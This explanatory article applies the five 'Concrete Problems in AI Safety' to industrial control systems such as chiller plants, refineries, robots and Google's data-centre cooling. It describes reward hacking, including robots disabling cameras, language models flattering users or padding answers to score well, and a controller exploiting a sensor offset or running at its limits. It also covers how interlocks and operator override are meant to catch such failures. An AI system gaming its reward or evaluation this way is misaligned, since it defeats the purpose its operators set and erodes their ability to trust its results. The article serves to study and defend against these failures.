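# Reward hacking, safe exploration and other AI safety problems in industrial and physical systems

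## Five safety problems and how an industrial plant is controlled

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence systems cause harm and how their designers can prevent it. Much of the field's writing concerns software such as chatbots and game-playing programs. But machine learning programs also run cooling plants, move robots and adjust industrial machinery, where a bad decision can wreck equipment or injure someone. Engineers were running such plants and keeping them safe long before machine learning, and they have their own vocabulary for this work.

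### Five ways to cause an accident

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes five ways in which a machine-learning system can cause an accident, meaning unintended harm that results from poor design. Public discussion at the time focused heavily on superintelligent machines, and Amodei and his colleagues wanted problems that researchers could start experimenting on immediately. They illustrated each one with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The list is still a standard starting point a decade later, and *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) uses it to introduce AI alignment.

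*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sorts the five problems by where the design went wrong. Two begin with a wrong objective, so even a system that learned perfectly from unlimited data would do harm by pursuing it.

A negative side effect is harm to something that the objective does not mention. The robot knocks over a vase because the shortest route to the mess runs through it. A designer who thinks of the vase can subtract points for breaking it, but nobody can list everything else in an office that the robot could damage, such as sockets it could short or walls it could scrape. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so the system will cause a large disruption for a tiny gain on its task.

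Reward hacking means earning a high reward, the number that a learning system maximises, in a way that defeats the designer's purpose. A robot rewarded for seeing no messes can switch off its camera, and one rewarded for each mess it cleans can make new ones. In either case the office may never get clean, whereas the robot that breaks the vase at least does its job. The term now covers language models too. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) defines it as exploiting gaps in an evaluation system to get high scores without meeting the real objective, and its examples include flattering the user and padding answers.

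Scalable oversight is the problem of an objective that takes too much time or effort to check often. The designer knows what good behaviour looks like, or can ask someone who does. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper and put aside a stray phone, and asking the office workers whether they have lost anything is a decent test, but nobody can ask them after every object. Training therefore relies on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt on the floor, and these are also easy to hack. This is one way the five problems overlap.

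The remaining two problems can arise even when the objective is correct, because the system has too little data, badly chosen data, or too simple a model of the world to make good decisions. Safe exploration means trying new actions in order to learn, without causing serious or irreversible harm. For example, the cleaning robot should experiment with mopping strategies, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained on and those it now meets. Cleaning methods that work in an office might be dangerous on a factory floor. A learning system can also assign high confidence to a wrong answer, so that no alarm goes off. Amodei and colleagues therefore wanted a system that often performs well in new conditions and detects when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or call a person.

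The paper's abstract describes these last two problems as bad behaviour "during the learning process". The longer explanation in the body, in terms of data and models, seems better because distributional shift can cause harm long after learning has stopped.

The paper also argued that a machine in direct control of an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct, whereas a speech recogniser that hands its output to a person has limited scope for harm. How much this applies to a real plant depends on what stands between the learning program and the equipment.

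### A chiller plant from the bottom up

A chiller plant makes cold water for the air conditioning of a large building. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describe the kind of plant on which they later tested a learning controller. Water circulates in two separate loops. In the chilled-water loop, cold water picks up heat from the building's air and returns to the chiller, a large refrigeration machine that moves the heat into the condenser-water loop. This second loop carries the heat to a cooling tower outside, where evaporation releases it to the atmosphere. Pumps drive both loops. Larger plants have several chillers, towers and pumps, partly for capacity and partly as spares.

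Every level of the control system uses feedback loops. The 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the parts of a loop. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller, the program that decides what the equipment does next, compares the measurement with a setpoint, the value that someone has told the loop to hold. The controller then sends a command to an actuator, such as a valve, switch or motor, which changes the process. The sensor measures the change, and the cycle repeats.

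Suppose that a chiller has a setpoint of 44°F (about 7°C) for the water leaving it, and the sensor in the outlet pipe reads 46°F. The controller makes the compressor work harder until the reading falls, then eases off. Most loops of this sort use a formula called PID, for proportional, integral and derivative. Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues (2026), in *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control*, put its popularity in industry down to simplicity, robustness and low cost. With $e(t)$ for the error, the gap between reading and setpoint at time $t$, the command is

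$$u(t) = K_p\,e(t) + K_i \int_0^t e(\tau)\,d\tau + K_d\,\frac{de(t)}{dt}.$$

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. A technician tunes the three constants. The formula does not account for energy, comfort or whether 44°F was a sensible choice.

That choice belongs to the supervisory layer, which picks setpoints for the loops below it and decides which machines run. Warmer chilled water makes the chiller more efficient, by roughly 3% per kelvin in the plant simulated for *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?* (2026). But warmer water carries away less heat per litre, so the pumps have to move more of it. Pump power rises with about the cube of the flow, so 10% more flow takes about a third more power. The best setpoint in the simulated plant fell from about 7.75°C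 at low cooling loads to about 5.6°C at high ones.

The cooling tower involves a similar trade-off, since running its fans harder uses more power but gives the chiller colder water, which reduces the chiller's power use. The best number of chillers to run also depends on the load. In one of the plants that Luo and colleagues studied, two chillers used more power than one at a load of 200 tons (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts) but less at 800 tons.

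Most plants decide all this with a list of rules, called a sequence of operations, which engineers write from experience and basic physics. Luo and colleagues argue that no one can easily write rules that come close to the best efficiency in all conditions, because there are too many possible combinations of setpoints and the equipment, weather and load keep changing. Their argument is plausible but does not hold everywhere. In another of the simulated cases in *When does deep reinforcement learning pay off in HVAC supervisory control?*, a learning controller that chose the condenser-water setpoint and the number of chillers arrived at essentially the rule that engineers already use, and a well-tuned version of that rule could be improved by at most 1.3%.

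Interlocks are simple safeguards, separate from the controller, that block an action or shut equipment down when a reading crosses a limit. If water stops moving through a chiller while the compressor keeps running, the water can freeze and damage the heat exchanger. The manufacturer Trane's guidance page *Are flow switches required for both the evaporator and condenser water loops?* therefore requires a flow-sensing switch in each of the two water loops. The switch must stop the compressor, or keep it from starting, if the flow drops below a minimum. The standard chiller control drawings of Missouri S&T, a US university, use different symbols for hard-wired interlocks and software signals. A hard-wired switch works the same whatever setpoint the supervisory layer has sent.

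Chillers also have software protection that is less drastic than a shutdown. A Trane manual for its CVGF chillers describes a routine that holds the machine just short of its low-temperature cutout. The chilled water may then miss its setpoint, but the chiller keeps running and the cutout is still available as a backup.

Where the hazards are greater, as in refineries and chemical works, the interlocks form a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and actuators. Engineers traditionally kept this system physically apart from the ordinary control system, so that a failure in one would not disable the other. NIST notes that some modern designs let the two communicate or even put both in a single device. Their independence therefore needs to be checked in each plant.

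The operator is the person or team responsible for running the plant. Operators watch its state on screens, adjust setpoints and can take over by hand. In the plants that Luo and colleagues worked on, the old rules controlled the equipment by default, and the learning controller took over only after an operator flipped a switch. Control returned to the rules if the learning controller broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or failed to produce an action. The building management system, the software that ran the plant, also checked each action for safety and could alter it before it reached the equipment.

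Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues distinguish four ways to use a learning program in this structure. It can tune the constants of an existing PID loop, replace the loop, work together with a predictive controller, or sit in the supervisory layer and choose setpoints and schedules. The physical loop is the same in all four, but the program's authority over the actuators differs. A program that replaces the loop commands the valve directly, while one that chooses setpoints acts through loops that engineers have already tuned.

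Plant engineers often draw the layers as a numbered stack called the Purdue Model. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, supervision at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published in December 2025 by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, places predictive machine learning mostly at levels 0 to 3 and large language models mostly at levels 4 and 5.

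### Two ways to choose setpoints without fixed rules

Model predictive control uses a mathematical model of the plant and a forecast of the cooling load to work out which sequence of actions would use the least energy over a coming period, called the horizon, without crossing any limit. The controller carries out only the first action, then takes fresh measurements and solves the problem again. According to *A Receding Horizon Reinforcement Learning Framework for Campus Chiller Energy Management* (2025), the method's strengths are that engineers can interpret its decisions and write limits into it explicitly, and its main weakness is that it is highly sensitive to errors in the model. In simulations in *Data Center Chiller Plant Optimization via Mixed-Integer Nonlinear Differentiable Predictive Control* (2026), a predictive controller chose which chillers ran and at what setpoints, and used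 up to 11% less energy than an industrial rule-based controller. That controller was a neural network that the researchers had trained in advance against the plant model, so predictive control and machine learning already overlap.

In reinforcement learning, a controller learns by trial which actions bring the highest total reward. In the usual notation (e.g. Bista, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning*), the controller observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$, and its policy $\pi$ is the rule that turns states into actions. For the chiller plant, Luo and colleagues used 50 sensor values as the state. Each action combined 12 choices, including a water temperature between 40 and 52°F for each of three chillers, the flow of condenser water, and the number of pumps and towers to run. The reward was the negative of the plant's energy use over five minutes, so using less energy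 earned more reward. Neural networks trained on the plant's records predicted how an action would affect energy use. Every five minutes the controller scored up to 100,000 candidate actions and usually took the one with the lowest predicted energy use.

This approach is attractive because nobody has to build and maintain a detailed physical model of each building, but it needs a lot of data. One plant yields only about 300 samples a day, one every five minutes. The team had no accurate simulator (a computer model of the plant) to train the controller in, so the controller had to learn on the real equipment. Other projects do train in simulators, but then someone still has to build the model.

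### The control problem in symbols

Both methods can work on the same underlying problem. Luo and colleagues write it, with slightly different symbols, as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}\,r_t\right]$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x \le a_t \le y \;\text{ for every } t, \qquad c(s_t,\dots,s_{T_c}) \le u.$$

The first line defines the best policy as the one with the highest expected total reward over $T$ time steps. The reward is an expected value because weather and building load can't be predicted exactly. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In practice, the team set $\gamma$ to 1 and cut the sum off after 15 minutes, which building managers found easier to understand. The calculation therefore leaves out any effect an action has on energy use after those 15 minutes.

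The second line gives two kinds of limits, called constraints in the literature. Limits on actions, $x \le a_t \le y$, keep each command within a range. The controller can always satisfy them because it can check each command before sending it.

Limits on sensor readings are harder to respect. The function $c$ might pick out the highest reading of one temperature sensor between now and step $T_c$, and $u$ might be 45°F. Whether the plant stays under 45°F depends on the weather, the load and actions with delayed effects, so the controller can only predict the reading and discard actions that seem likely to push it over. The chiller controller had 59 limits of the first kind and 24 on sensor readings, and its designers promised only that it would respect the 24 if its predictions were correct. They could have turned these limits into penalties in the reward instead, but found it very hard to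 get specific numbers for the size of each penalty.

### What the operator wants, what the instruments measure, what the controller is rewarded for

None of these symbols stands for what the operator wants. The operator of a chiller plant wants comfortable people, fresh and reasonably dry air, machines that last and a low electricity bill. The instruments measure only flows, pressures, power and the temperatures at particular points in particular pipes. The reward is narrower still, because it comes from a single measured quantity, energy use, which is the controller's target.

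The reward is negative energy use, so its maximum is zero, which the controller could reach by shutting the plant down. Only the limits prevent this. In this design, they have to specify nearly everything the operator wants apart from a low energy bill. If the operator wants something that no limit covers, only the interlocks may stop the controller from sacrificing it to save energy.

Amodei and colleagues call the gap between purpose and measurement a partially observed goal. The cleaning robot's task is to keep the office clean, but it can check cleanliness only through an imperfect camera, so the designer ends up rewarding what the camera shows. The supply water temperature is likewise a proxy for the comfort of people several floors away.

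A second gap opens when a designer rewards a measurement that normally goes along with success. A designer might notice that the robot normally uses more bleach when it cleans well, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then pour bleach down the drain to earn the reward. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once someone optimises the measure hard.

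In the chiller experiments, the learning controller could have met a measured temperature limit without keeping the water cold enough. Each chiller had its own sensor, and another sensor measured the temperature in the common supply pipe, where the limit of 45°F applied. One chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the pipe sensor, so setting the chiller to 45°F gave a pipe reading of 43°F, colder than necessary. The controller picked up the discrepancy from the data and set the chiller to 47°F, which brought the pipe reading to exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues list this among the improvements that the controller discovered. It was an improvement if the pipe sensor was accurate, which it probably was, since the team's data also show a jump when someone recalibrated the chillers' own sensors. If the pipe sensor had been the faulty one, the building would have received water at 47°F while the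 limit appeared to hold, and the controller would have earned the same reward.

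## The case that physical systems share the problems of general agents

Amodei and colleagues thought it more fruitful to see wrong objectives as "emerging from general causes" that make the right objective hard for anyone to choose. They rejected the view that bad objectives "reflect failures in competence by individual designers". A faulty sensor in a supply pipe looks like that kind of failure, because someone should have calibrated it and given the controller a second reading to compare. But if Amodei and colleagues are right, a chiller plant has the same underlying problems as a cleaning robot or a game-playing program, and hiring better designers will only help a bit.

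### General causes of bad objectives

The 2016 paper lists six ways in which a reward can go wrong. Two of them, the partially observed goal and Goodhart's law, already came up in the discussion of the chiller plant. A third is complexity. The more strategies a system can choose from, the more likely one of them is a hack, just as a longer program is more likely to contain a bug. Rewards that refer to abstract ideas such as tidiness may need a neural network to compute them, and the network can give absurdly high scores to strange inputs. A reward can also create a feedback loop. If a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, one that gets a brief burst of early clicks can dominate permanently. Finally, physical hardware, such as a sensor or a set of transistors, has to compute the reward, and a system with enough access could tamper with it.

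These causes don't all apply equally to a plant. An energy meter gives a plain number, so abstract rewards are hardly an issue. But every plant's goal is only partially observed, and the control method adds complexity because a search as wide as the chiller controller's can find combinations of settings that no engineer thought to forbid.

The main evidence for general causes is that the same failure occurs in unrelated fields. Amodei and colleagues mention a genetic algorithm, a program that improves designs by repeated variation and selection, whose task was to produce a circuit that keeps time. It instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC. Lehman (2019), in *Evolutionary Computation and AI Safety*, adds cases that involve no computer. The French colonial government in Hanoi paid people for rat tails to get rid of rats, and people started farming rats.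 Lehman concludes that designing incentives is generally difficult and that people are habitually overconfident about their ability to do it. These anecdotes make individual incompetence a poor explanation, but people remember them because they are striking, so they are weak evidence of how often a plant engineer would make such a mistake.

Control engineers encountered a related problem when adaptive controllers came into use in the 1970s and 1980s. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes this problem, known as "bursting". An adaptive controller keeps estimating the unknown coefficients of its model of the plant while it runs. When the plant is steady for a long time, the incoming signal varies too little to determine those coefficients, so the estimates drift until the plant starts to oscillate. The oscillation makes the signal informative again,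 the estimates recover, and the plant returns to normal. An operator who has not heard of bursting would find this incomprehensible. According to Williams and Yampolskiy, the designers could not have predicted it because it happened only when the controller was running the real plant.

Bursting comes from too little data rather than a wrong objective. It matters here because it arises from the ability to learn, which a simple thermostat lacks.

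Williams and Yampolskiy also argue that a system that hacks its reward is "simply doing what was specified", and that a system prevented from hacking will always get less reward. "Always" seems too strong, since some hacks yield less reward than doing the intended task. But where a hack yields more, the incentive to hack remains after each patch, and the system will exploit the next loophole it finds.

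### From a bad objective to broken equipment

A bad objective in a video game does little harm. Arguing from that case to an accident in an industrial plant takes three steps.

An optimiser will accept a harm that its objective omits if doing so improves its score. Suppose that a controller's reward counts energy and ignores wear. One action uses 100 kilowatt-hours and is gentle on the machines, while another uses 99.9 and ruins a bearing. The controller picks the second, because the small saving raises its reward and the damage does not lower it. Amodei and colleagues expect such side effects to be bad on average, because the existing state of the world may already reflect what people want. This seems even more true of a plant than of an office, since engineers have spent years adjusting the plant. The designer cannot forbid every side effect, because some are unavoidable. *Social Impact*,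 a section of an AI textbook, gives the example of a delivery robot that should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants. A pump likewise wears a little whenever it runs, so someone has to decide how much wear is acceptable.

The second step is that more autonomy removes the person who would have caught the mistake. Amodei and colleagues said three trends could worsen all five problems: reinforcement learning (which ties a system closely to its surroundings), more complex systems and environments, and growing autonomy. Their example of autonomy was an industrial controller whose harms people may be unable to correct. They also noted that having a person approve risky actions may not work, because a learning system may need to take too many exploratory actions for anyone to check, or take them too fast for anyone to judge.

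The chiller controller has these amplifiers to different degrees. It learns by reinforcement on the real equipment. Its environment is fairly complex, though much less so than an office with people and pets in it. Its autonomy is limited, since an operator has to switch it on and can take over. But the override only helps if the operator notices the problem and still knows how to run the plant. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a petrochemical plant that keeps its formal override procedures but loses the practical ability to run safely without AI for 24 to 72 hours, because nobody practices doing so. The worry is plausible, but the post bases it on studies of aviation, process control and clinical decision support, and notes that nobody has measured the pattern across the petrochemical sector.

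The third step is that a software update cannot undo physical harm. Amodei and colleagues conceded that in "today's relatively simple systems" reward hacking may not occur, or that developers can correct it without much harm. An advertising program with a broken feedback loop loses some revenue until somebody replaces it. Lehman makes the same concession about simulated robots, where an exploit wastes only time and effort. Software developers rely on patching failures after they happen, which is no longer acceptable when a failure destroys the machine. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys safety in embodied AI, which is AI that senses and acts through a physical body. It calls physical actions "typically irreversible" and adds that a system's motion can amplify an error before anything corrects it.

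Irreversibility is a matter of degree. A building that gets too warm for an hour cools down again, but a chiller whose heat exchanger has frozen and burst does not recover. So this step of the argument is strongest for actions that push equipment close to its limits, where engineers traditionally put interlocks.

The 2016 paper also addresses interlocks. A robot helicopter can have a hard-coded routine that takes over and gains altitude whenever it gets too close to the ground. Amodei and colleagues agreed that this works well if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them in advance. They doubted that it would work for a system running a power grid, which can fail in too many ways to list. Such a system might wrongly detect, with high confidence, a power shortage in a region, send more power, and overload the grid. The most important disagreement between this view and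 its critics is probably whether a particular plant is more like the helicopter or the grid.

### Robots and cars

Lehman examined all five problems in evolutionary robotics, in which a program breeds robot controllers by scoring them with a fitness function, copying the best and mutating the copies. He found that the problems have little opportunity to appear in the usual experiments. A typical simulated robot drives around an enclosure that contains only walls and task-related objects, such as a light switch or tokens to collect. Negative side effects are "often impossible by definition" because the robot cannot damage itself or anything important. When researchers move a controller to a real robot, they tend to build an equally bare physical arena, run the test once and watch it closely.

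The other four problems also tend to be missing from published work. Experimenters patch a hackable fitness function until it works, and they often don't report the early failures because these look like their own mistakes. Karl Sims, for example, rewarded simulated creatures for moving forward, and evolution at first produced tall, rigid bodies that fell forward. Researchers rarely pursue tasks that lack a reliable score that is easy to obtain, so the oversight problem seldom comes up. They build safeguards for each robot by hand, which keeps exploration safe. Some test a controller only in the situations they trained it on, which hides distributional shift.

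Lehman expected the problems to return once robots work in open environments or among people. For instance, mutating a safe walking controller may make it unsafe, and in some robotics domains most mutations produce degenerate behaviour. He also suspected that solving safe exploration requires some human oversight, because a system can learn what is dangerous only from an accurate model of the world, from labelled examples of every danger, or from a supervisor who stops it in time.

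His chapter is an insider's account of a field's habits and doesn't count failures. It also partly supports the other side. If researchers can remove side effects by controlling the environment, perhaps engineers can too, and a locked machine room is more like a bare arena than like an office.

*Concrete Problems for Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (McAllister, Gal and colleagues, 2017) models its title on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. It concentrates on what happens when a vehicle's software meets an unfamiliar situation, which is closest to distributional shift, rather than working through the earlier paper's five problems. Such software is usually a pipeline in which one part perceives the scene, the next predicts how other road users will move, and the last decides what to do. In the first fatal crash of an assisted driving system, the perception software mistook the white side of a trailer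 for bright sky, and the planning software acted on the mistake.

McAllister and colleagues proposed that each part of the vehicle's software should pass on probabilities instead of a single verdict. For example, when an oncoming car is about to turn across the vehicle's path, the planner will carry on if the perception software reports only that the car is not signalling, but it can slow down if the software reports some chance that it is. They did not test the proposal on the road.

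They cited the 2016 paper only once, for the point that metrics are hard to specify without unintended consequences, but they gave good examples. A vehicle that minimises collisions and nothing else will never move, just as the chiller controller could minimise energy use by shutting the plant down. A perception program trained on its own may give as much weight to outlining the clouds accurately as to identifying the vehicle ahead. So a second group of researchers, working on a different machine, ran into both the omitted objective and the misleading proxy. Their paper adds little on side effects and exploration.

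The survey by Feng and colleagues, published in September 2026, is newer but offers limited support. It mentions the five problems in only one sentence, as concrete safety problems relevant to embodied agents, in a passage on how a planning program can choose an unsafe action even when its perception is correct. Most of the survey concerns hardware faults and deliberate attacks, including attacks on robots run by general-purpose models. Its history of robot safety, which it divides into three periods, supports the argument better. Industrial robots brought a concern with failing components, and robots that work beside people brought limits on force and contact. The third period added "behavioral safety", which covers hazards that come from a system's own decisions while every component works as intended. Its typical risks include specification gaming, another name for reward hacking. Feng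 and colleagues insist that the older concerns remain, so a robot still needs its mechanical interlocks.

### Refineries

Process safety is the engineering discipline of preventing disasters in plants that handle hazardous materials. Ian Sutton, who writes a newsletter on the subject, applies the argument to an oil refinery in *Process Safety, Gorillas and AI*. The title draws an analogy with gorillas, which are endangered because human priorities overshadow theirs, even though nobody wishes them harm. Sutton observes that accidents in refineries and chemical plants are often side effects of pursuing production, efficiency and schedule goals, and asks where an AI system would draw the line between those goals and safety.

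Sutton's example is a controller that maximises throughput in a crude unit, the part of a refinery that distils crude oil. The designers correctly forbid it to overheat the furnace or flood the distillation column. The controller then learns that running very close to those limits raises production by 1 to 2%, and it stays there. Sutton calls the result "obedient but unsafe" because the controller has broken no rule, but a drifting instrument or a sticky valve that would once have been harmless can now push the unit out of control.

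The example is hypothetical, though Sutton says that many existing control systems already tend this way. The mathematics supports his claim. When reward keeps rising as a reading approaches its limit $u$, the best permitted policy is to hold the reading at $u$, or as near to it as random disturbances allow. The chiller controller did this when it brought the supply water to 45°F. If the disturbances follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, halving a plant's margin from $3\sigma$ to $1.5\sigma$ raises the share of time it spends beyond the limit from about 0.13% to about 6.7%, roughly a fifty-fold increase.

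An engineer would reply that the designers should have set the limit lower. That is right for this hazard, and running at the limit is fine if it already includes enough margin. Defenders of the general-causes argument can answer that this is the same problem as in the vase example, because the designers need to have thought of the hazard and to know how large a disturbance to expect. It may also be unclear whose job this is. *When AI Safety Meets Process Safety* points out that process engineers optimised production, safety engineers studied hazardous scenarios, and AI specialists worried about how models behave, each with their own vocabulary. It argues that this separation becomes inadequate once an AI system adjusts optimisation objectives or influences operating decisions.

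### Predictions for a plant with a clear target

If bad objectives have general causes, competent teams working independently should see similar failures at plants where everyone agrees on the target, such as energy used per hour. The reading should improve while the plant does not. Some harm should occur while the controller stays within every limit and no alarm sounds. Engineers should also have to add limits after the controller starts running, as its actions reveal gaps in the original list.

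The failures should become more common as the amplifiers increase. A controller that commands many actuators, plans over days and runs unattended should fail in these ways more often than one that picks two setpoints for the next 15 minutes while an operator watches. This is the most useful prediction because Amodei and colleagues allowed that simple systems may show no problem, so a lack of failures in one small plant would hardly count against their argument. Better evidence against it would be a lack of failures in large, highly autonomous plants, especially if a short list of limits written at the start had been enough to prevent them.

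Published success stories are weak evidence either way. If plant engineers behave like Lehman's roboticists, they fix early exploits during commissioning and never publish them. Commissioning logs and near-miss reports would then be better evidence than final energy figures.

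## The case that measurable targets and fixed limits make the problems manageable

Engineers who put learning controllers into service tend to start with the energy meter. Luo and colleagues list energy use as a "natural reward function" among their reasons for using reinforcement learning on cooling plants. An office has no such direct measure of cleanliness. On this view, the cleaning robot is a poor guide to industry, because a plant lacks most of what makes the robot's objective hard to write. The view is mostly implicit in how engineers design their systems, and they don't usually present it as a reply to Amodei and colleagues.

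### A meter, known limits and a few settings

A plant differs from the office in four ways that matter here. An instrument measures the target. Operators know from experience which temperatures, pressures and flows are dangerous. The controller can change only a few settings, each within a fixed range. It also runs on top of control loops and interlocks that engineers have already tested.

The meter is useful because someone would otherwise have to construct the reward. But accurate measurements don't determine how to balance two goals that conflict. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes a learning program that orders stock for Alibaba's online shop Tmall. The company can measure exactly how often a product runs out and how long goods sit in the warehouse, but improving one tends to worsen the other. It therefore had to decide how to weigh them, and treated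 a one-percentage-point drop in stockouts as worth the same as a cut of about two days in warehouse time. Plant designers avoid most of this problem by making energy the only target and setting limits on everything else.

Since the controller can only predict whether it will keep the limits on sensor readings, Luo and colleagues added a margin for error. They trained several neural networks on the same data, each with different random starting weights, and used the disagreement between them as a measure of uncertainty. The controller keeps an action $a$ only if

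$$\mu_c(a) + \alpha\,\sigma_c(a) \le u,$$

where $\mu_c$ is the networks' average prediction for the reading, $\sigma_c$ is the standard deviation of their predictions, $u$ is the limit and $\alpha$ sets how cautious the controller is. Suppose that the limit is 45°F, $\alpha$ is 1 and the average prediction is 44.5°F. If the standard deviation is 0.3°F, the total is 44.8°F and the action is allowed. If it is 0.8°F, the total is 45.3°F and the controller discards the action. This works well when the networks disagree about unfamiliar actions, but it offers no protection when they all make the same mistake.

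Even a well-designed learning controller can break a limit on an outcome fairly often. Rawat describes one that chooses how finely to compress each frame of a video to keep the file under a target bitrate. It exceeded the target on about 20% of 3,062 test videos, compared with 64% for the standard program. A slightly oversized video is harmless, but exceeding a pressure vessel's limit can be dangerous, which is why engineers want an interlock as a backup to the controller's predictions.

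Even a controller with few settings can take many different actions. Twelve settings with ten possible values each give a trillion combinations, and a combination can be harmful even if each value in it is permitted. The plant therefore needs limits on its readings as well as its settings, and safeguards that work even if the controller's predictions are wrong.

Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, argues for those safeguards in the trade magazine POWER. He writes that the energy industry has "no room for experimentation", and that an algorithm whose answers vary slightly may be fine for drafting a report but is a risk in a process plant. He wants AI tied to deterministic control logic, which always gives the same output for the same input, and he wants operators to keep final authority. Koch's company sells such systems, so this is a vendor's view. But the company is also taking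 a cautious approach at Yggdrasil, a Norwegian offshore project it is helping to build. The project's long-term goal is to start up the platforms with one button, while the AI tools now in development give alerts and recommendations to planners and operators.

Rawat's review of learning systems in commercial use, which leaves out games and robotics, also fits the engineers' view. The systems that companies deployed generally had a narrow set of controls, detailed records, a strong existing method to compare with, and guardrails against costly exploration. At one hotel chain, the learning program chose only the average discount, and a conventional optimiser then allocated the rooms. The review suggests that these conditions help, but it is hard to tell which matters most, because companies seldom deploy a learning system without them. Rawat adds that such applications are rare and that few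 have adequate documentation.

### How much of the five problems this removes

Measurable targets and fixed limits rule out the easiest forms of reward hacking. A controller scored by an energy meter has no human judge to flatter, and if it can send only pump speeds and water temperatures, it cannot rewrite the meter's software. It can still lower the reading by physical means that defeat the purpose, such as undercooling a part of the building that has no sensor.

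Negative side effects are less varied because the controller can't reach much. It can harm only the chillers, pumps and towers, and the people who depend on the cooling. Operators have seen many of the ways this equipment fails, and have set limits that prevent the harms they know about and can measure. The limits can miss damage that develops slowly or occurs where there is no instrument.

Fixed ranges also make exploration safer by ruling out the most extreme trial actions. Where a good simulator exists, the controller can make its early mistakes in simulation. The remaining danger comes from permitted actions whose effects are delayed or depend on other settings.

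Distributional shift is less serious if the old rules can take over in unfamiliar conditions, because the learned controller then doesn't have to perform well everywhere. But something has to detect those conditions in time, and as Amodei and colleagues pointed out, a learning system can be confident and wrong.

Routine oversight takes almost no effort, since meter readings can be used to score the controller every five minutes. The score does not measure how well the plant would withstand a fault that happens once in ten years.

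Much of this case depends on the list of limits being nearly complete. If it is, accidents should usually come from a broken instrument or a skipped check rather than from a harm that nobody listed. The list seems most likely to be nearly complete in a mature plant, which is closer to the robot helicopter than to the power grid.

### Google's data-centre cooling system

The best-known example started as a source of advice. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced a system that recommended settings for cooling Google's data centres. DeepMind had trained neural networks on past records from thousands of sensors to predict a ratio called power usage effectiveness (PUE):

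$$\text{PUE} = \frac{\text{total energy used by the building}}{\text{energy used by the computing equipment}}.$$

A PUE of 1 would mean all the energy went to computing. Two more sets of networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour, so that the system could avoid recommending actions that would break an operating limit. Operators vetted the recommendations and carried them out by hand.

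The operators learned from the advice, for example that spreading the cooling load over more machines could be better. But they complained that following it took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the system that replaced the advisory one and controlled the cooling directly. Every five minutes, a program in the cloud took a snapshot of the cooling system from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predicted how different combinations of actions would affect future energy use, and the program chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use within the safety limits. The data centre's own control system then checked the chosen actions and carried them out.

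This is the growing autonomy that Amodei and colleagues worried about, and it happened for the mundane reason that approving every action was tedious. To compensate for the loss of that human check, Google and DeepMind used eight safety mechanisms:

1. The controller estimates its confidence in each possible action and discards actions with low confidence.
2. Two layers of verification check the chosen actions. The cloud program compares them with limits that the operators have defined, and the local control system compares them with its own limits.
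3. The cloud program and the physical plant stay in constant communication. Gamble and Gao don't elaborate, but a remote controller could otherwise act on old readings.
4. Continuous monitoring looks for violations of the safety limits while the AI is in control.
5. If a violation occurs, the system automatically switches to a neutral state.
6. The switch is gradual, so that handing over control does not itself jolt the equipment.
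7. The conventional rules remain available as a backup and run the plant whenever AI control ends.
8. Operators can take over at any time, and their commands supersede the AI's.

These safeguards are serious, and several would still work if the neural networks failed completely. However, most depend on somebody having written the right limits. If no limit covers wear, for example, the system could slowly ruin a pump unless the confidence estimate ruled out the action as unfamiliar or an operator noticed the damage and stepped in. A second layer of checks also adds little if it uses the same faulty sensor as the first.

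The controller found strategies that the operators had not expected. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that it learned to use winter conditions to make colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Discoveries like this are why engineers want a learning controller, but they also mean that the limits have to be safe for combinations of settings that the plant has rarely used and operators have less experience with.

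Gamble and Gao wrote that the system was operating "safely and dependably", but they did not report how often each mechanism had intervened or whether operators had added limits after the launch. That information would have been better evidence for the engineers' case than the energy savings.

### What the savings figures measure

The 2016 figure of 40% is the reduction in energy used for cooling. DeepMind tested the system at a live data centre by turning its recommendations on and off. It said the saving was equivalent to a 15% reduction in PUE overhead, the energy used for anything other than computing. The two figures imply that cooling accounted for about three-eighths of the overhead.

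People often misreport the 15% cut in overhead energy. eWeek's *Google Uses AI to Save Energy in Its Data Centers* (2016) described it as a cut in overall energy use. Suppose a data centre uses 12 units of overhead energy for every 100 units of computing, giving it a PUE of 1.12. Cutting the overhead by 15% saves 1.8 units out of 112, or about 1.6% of the total. Data Centre Magazine (2026) called it a 15% improvement in PUE. In this example, that would lower the PUE to about 0.95, which is impossible because a building can't use less energy than the computers inside it.

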